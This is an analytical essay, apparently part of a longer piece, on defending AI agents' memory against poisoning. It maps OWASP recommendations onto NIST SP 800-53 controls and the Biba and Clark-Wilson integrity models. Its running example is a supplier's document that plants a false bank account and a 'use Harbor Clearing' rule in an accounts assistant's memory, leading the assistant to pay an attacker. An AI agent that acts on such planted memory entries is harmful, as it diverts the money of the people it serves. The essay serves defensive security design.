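NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, or SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls for protecting computer systems. Its fifth and current revision came out in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, but it has a counterpart for each of the main controls for protecting agent memory.

| Memory control | Counterpart in SP 800-53 | What the older control involves | Effect on the false account number |
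|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance tag | AC-16, security and privacy attributes; AC-4(19), validation of metadata | Attaching labels to information and checking them | Helps only if the label names the supplier's document |
| Limits on what an entry can influence | AC-4, information flow enforcement | Letting information move only where the organisation has authorised it | Could block the payment if the company forbids documents to set account numbers |
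| Isolation | AC-3, access enforcement; SC-7(21), isolation of system components | Restricting access and separating parts of a system | None, because the attack stays within one user's memory |
| Write screening | SI-10, information input validation; SI-3, malicious code protection | Checking the format of inputs and scanning for harmful code | None, because the number has the right format and contains no code |
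| Hashes and signatures | SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity; SC-8(1), protection during transmission | Detecting changes to information | None, because the number never changed after the assistant saved it |
| Expiry | SI-12, information management and retention | Keeping information as law and operations require | Helps only if the entry expires before the payment |
| Monitoring | SI-4, system monitoring; AU-12, audit record generation | Looking for attacks and recording events | Helps an investigator, though the payment looks normal |
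| Rollback | CP-10, system recovery and reconstitution | Returning a system to a known state | Stops later payments once someone finds the fraud |

Some of these pairs are very close. NIST's guidance on malicious code would cover much of what OWASP recommends under ASI06 if it applied to memory entries instead of files. NIST tells organisations to scan files from outside, block or quarantine anything harmful, alert a named person and plan for false alarms. Where scanning can't detect the code, organisations have to rely on other controls, such as monitoring and trusted procurement.

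Other pairs of controls match less closely. Retention rules mostly concern how long an organisation needs its records, whereas OWASP wants unverified memory to expire in case it contains undetected poison. NIST warns that matching controls in a table doesn't make them equivalent, and that such comparisons can be subjective.

### Whether they already cover memory

Many of the controls in SP 800-53 have blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, NIST asks in SC-7(20) for the ability to isolate "organization-defined system components" from the rest of the system, which is useful when a component's origin is questionable. A company could write "the agent's memory store" in that blank, so the older controls can apply to memory.

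Established data-integrity controls protect an agent's memory only if someone thinks to include it. A company that copies its answers from an older system will list databases and servers, and may leave the agent's memory without any controls. OWASP's guidance makes a practical contribution by naming memory and the ways it can be poisoned, even where the protections are old.

Input validation also doesn't suit memory well. *SI-10 Information Input Validation* gives the example of a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects 387, "abc" and "%K%". A similar check could confirm that an account number has the right number of digits, but the attacker's account number would have the right number too.

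The control is also limited to inputs to the system, and the assistant writes its note inside the system. A company that validated the supplier's document in March could reasonably think it had done what the control requires. To apply the control to the note as well, the company would have to treat the memory store as a separate system and the assistant as an outside source of data.

### The main objection

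The main objection to the sceptic is that the most common integrity controls only detect changes made by someone without permission. In the accounts example, nobody made such a change, so a hash check does not flag the false entry.

Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco who co-leads OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, told Help Net Security in an interview that the danger is that an attacker will "alter what the model later recognizes as legitimate context", rather than corrupt memory in the classic sense.

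An agent can also treat stored text as an instruction. The comment "use Harbor Clearing from now on" does nothing in an ordinary ledger until a person reads it, but in an agent's memory it can redirect every later reimbursement.

The problem described in this part of the objection is older than it may seem. The control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* already lists cross-site scripting among the attacks that input validation prevents. Xie and colleagues compare memory poisoning to cross-site scripting, which in its stored form also turns saved data into instructions.

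The usual remedy in web development is to encode the few characters that mark the start of a script, so that the browser displays them as text. This doesn't work for a language model, because its instructions and data are both ordinary sentences, with no equivalent characters to encode.

### Biba's answer from 1977

The sceptic can reply that older theory addressed authorised programs that handle untrustworthy data. Kenneth Biba of the research organisation MITRE worked on this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted to protect military information from sabotage as well as disclosure.

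In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Biba distinguishes direct threats, such as overwriting a protected file, from indirect ones, in which a program relies on data or code from a malicious source. He compares a direct threat to an attack with a knife and an indirect one to poison hidden in food. He writes that stopping indirect threats requires knowing the original source of information and the path it has taken every time a program uses it; a good provenance tag records both the source and the path.

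Biba's model gives an integrity level to each active program, or subject, and to each store of information, or object. Let il(s) be the level of subject s and il(o) the level of object o. His strict integrity policy has two main rules:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

So a program can't read anything less trustworthy than itself or change anything more trustworthy. Biba proved that low-integrity information then can't reach a high-integrity object by any route. If information can pass from object o₁ to object oₙ₊₁ through a series of permitted reads and writes, then

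il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁)

The accounts attack works only if the false number passes from the supplier's document into the assistant's note, and from the note into the payment order. If the document is low-integrity and payment orders are high-integrity, at least one of those steps breaks an integrity rule, however the assistant words its note. The origin labels in Louck's more recent design use a similar idea.

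The model also covers stored text that works as an instruction. Biba treats running a program as a form of reading, because a computer has to read instructions before following them. A high-integrity assistant therefore could not read the Harbor Clearing rule, whether it counted as data or as a command.

#### What each of his policies would do

Biba also described less rigid policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level then falls to the level of whatever it has read:

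il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)}

The table applies this policy and three others to an assistant that starts each session at a high level.

| Policy | March | April | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The assistant can't read the supplier's document | It has no false number to use | Much useful information is out of reach |
| Low-water mark | It reads the document and drops to a low level, so its note is low too | It reads the note, drops again and can't make the payment | One low-integrity note blocks all high-integrity work until a restart |
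| Ring policy | It reads the document, stays at a high level and can save the number as trusted | It pays the attacker | The assistant has to validate everything it reads |
| Audit only | It saves the number, with a record of the low-integrity source | It pays the attacker, and the record marks the payment as suspect | The policy prevents nothing |

Current memory systems recreate most of these choices. Tags used only for investigations resemble the audit policy. A system that lets the model decide how much weight to give a source resembles the ring policy, which Biba considered safe only if someone had verified that the program validates its data properly.

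Biba also explained why ordinary permissions aren't enough. A list of users who may change a file can stop a stranger from overwriting it. But it can't reliably prevent indirect changes, because a permitted user may pass on someone else's bad data, as the accounts assistant did in March.

### Clark and Wilson's answer from 1987

Biba's strict policy would be hard to apply in an accounts department, where most new information comes from outside. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney developed an alternative based on commercial practice. Their 1987 paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

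The model separates two kinds of data. Constrained data items are the records a business relies on, such as its ledger or its supplier register. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including data from outside. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data. A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, and must be certified to do so for every possible input.

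In the accounts example, the supplier's document is unconstrained and the supplier register is constrained. A procedure for changing bank details might work like this:

1. The program receives the new account number and leaves the register unchanged.
2. An employee calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had.
3. A second employee approves the change.
4. The program updates the register, or rejects the number if the supplier doesn't confirm it.

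The payment program accepts account numbers only from the register, so even if the assistant remembers the number in the document, the program won't accept it from the assistant's memory. This rule is essentially OWASP's advice to require two factors before using a high-impact memory, but it defines more clearly what counts as verification.

The second employee is there because Clark and Wilson also required separation of duty, so that no one person controls a whole transaction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the same principle to agents. They recommend dividing work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. A Reader could process the supplier's document without being able to make a payment.

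Clark and Wilson also wanted regular checks that the data match the outside world. *Commercial Security*, a description of their model, explains that a business can count its stock or money and compare the result with its records. Such a check could expose the false account number.

### What a language model changes

Both models cover authorised writes, which everyday integrity controls miss. But they depend on knowing what the intermediate programs do with the data, which is much harder when one of those programs is a language model.

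#### Nobody can certify the model for every input

A programmer can test a short procedure for updating bank details and reason about every kind of input it might receive, but nobody can do that for a language model that reads arbitrary documents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that even identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions.

The model therefore can't serve as one of Clark and Wilson's certified procedures. A developer can still use their approach by treating everything the model writes as unconstrained data and using an ordinary program to accept or reject it. This works well for an account number, which the program can check against a register.

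Checking entries against an independent source works less well for much of what agents remember. A user can confirm a preference for aisle seats, but there is no record or physical count against which to check an entry such as "this supplier is usually flexible about deadlines". A company could keep such entries out of important decisions, but that would remove part of the reason for giving an agent a memory.

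#### Trusted and untrusted text mix in the context window

Under Biba's low-water mark policy, an agent's level falls as soon as it reads one low-integrity entry. Suppose 5% of the accounts assistant's entries come from outside documents, and the software loads 20 entries, chosen independently, for each task. The chance that at least one is low-integrity is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The assistant would lose its high integrity level in nearly two-thirds of its tasks. With 50 entries, it would do so in about 92% of them. Biba himself called the policy's behaviour in practice "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of its own work and has to restart to recover. A new session would restart the agent, but loading the same memories would lower its level again.

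More precise labels reduce this problem. Biba wrote that software has to enforce a policy at the same level of detail as the policy, so a rule about parts of a file needs controls on those parts. Xu and colleagues' rule does this for memory by giving each claim its own trust level.

The drawback of labeling claims is that the labels can miss an influence that adds no claim to memory. Suppose the user has told the assistant to call suppliers before accepting new bank details. A supplier's document includes a sentence suggesting that such warnings are out of date, and the model drops the user's instruction from its next summary. Every remaining claim came from the user, so it keeps its high trust level, even though the untrusted document has changed what the assistant will do.

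Biba's coarser rule would catch this, because it lowers the level of everything the assistant writes after reading the document. A developer must therefore choose between a rule that marks too much as untrusted and one that can miss an omission. Jiang and colleagues partly avoid this choice by hiding untrusted memories from the main model, but the model then can't reason about their contents.

#### A trusted source can still be wrong

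Under either model, information from an authoritative source can still be false. Biba defines integrity as keeping to a set standard of behaviour and makes no claim about how good the standard is. His proof also depends on correctly assigned integrity levels, just as Louck's proofs depend on correct origin labels.

A language model adds to this old problem because it gives little sign of doubt. A clerk who copied bank details from an email might remember being unsure about them, but a memory entry containing only the label "Supplier's account number" and some digits doesn't show whether the details were in doubt unless the software saves that information separately.

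### The agencies and Habler

Of the published guidance, the six agencies' position is closest to the sceptic's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", since they run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, using proven principles such as access management, continuous monitoring and layered defences. They argue that this makes governance consistent, and that the distinction between AI risks and other security risks is disappearing.

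There are good reasons for this view. A company with a separate team and rulebook for AI might protect the agent's prompts carefully but neglect its database password. MemoryTrap, for example, began with a hostile software package, a problem security teams already know.

The agencies call for AI-specific controls as well as established ones. They describe the relevant standards as immature and warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents. They conclude that agents bring risks beyond those of traditional software.

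In the interview with Help Net Security, Habler says memory is different because it is a "persistent control surface", meaning that it keeps shaping an agent's decisions and an attacker can therefore use it to steer the agent. He wants companies to govern memory as strictly as secrets (such as passwords and access keys), identities and essential system configurations, by tracking where entries came from, setting expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation. He also warns that companies often take a memory's permanence as a sign that it is accurate.

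#### Where they agree

The two positions are closer than they sound. Habler's remedies all come from existing security practice, and he doesn't call for a separate discipline. The agencies accept that agents create new risks. Their instruction hierarchy and Habler's separation of system instructions from untrusted content have much the same aim. On these points they differ mainly in emphasis, with the agencies writing about whole organisations and Habler about one part of an agent.

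#### Where they differ

The agencies and Habler differ on how much attention memory needs in its own right. The agencies treat it as one component among many, and a company can follow their guide without making anyone responsible for memory. Habler's approach would require someone to own the memory store, know what is in it and decide who may authorise changes. It is better suited to the accounts attack, because the false entry did its damage through a store that nobody treated as important.

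His comparisons have limits, though. Unlike a password, a remembered fact may have no issuer that can confirm or replace it. A false number can also survive in a summary, whereas an expired password stops working everywhere at once.

System configurations are a closer match to agent memory, because they also change how software behaves and people often review changes before they take effect. But agents save memory entries far more often than administrators change configurations. If 200 assistants saved 10,000 entries in a week, as they might, authorising them at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. Explicit authorisation is therefore realistic only for entries that could determine something like a payment.

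Habler also recommends scanning content as it passes between agents, which he describes as a kind of automated fact-checking. A scanner can check facts only if it has a reliable source to compare them against, such as a supplier register.

### NIST's planned guidance for agents

NIST is preparing control overlays to adapt its catalogue to AI, and these could settle some of these questions in practice. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with added guidance, tailored from a standard baseline.

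In its concept paper, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST describes AI risks as "distinct from traditional software" but proposes to handle them by adapting familiar controls. Its position is between those of the sceptic and the sceptic's critics, and close to that of the six agencies.

One planned volume in NIST's series covers single agents and groups of agents. According to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST will release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and intends to finish all the volumes in 2027.

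NIST could help most by specifying the details that SP 800-53 leaves to each organisation. It could list memory writes among the inputs that need validation, and state in the rules on information flow which sources may never set a payment's destination. If it specifies only encryption and access rights for the memory store, a company could meet the standard with an accounts assistant that would still pay the attacker.
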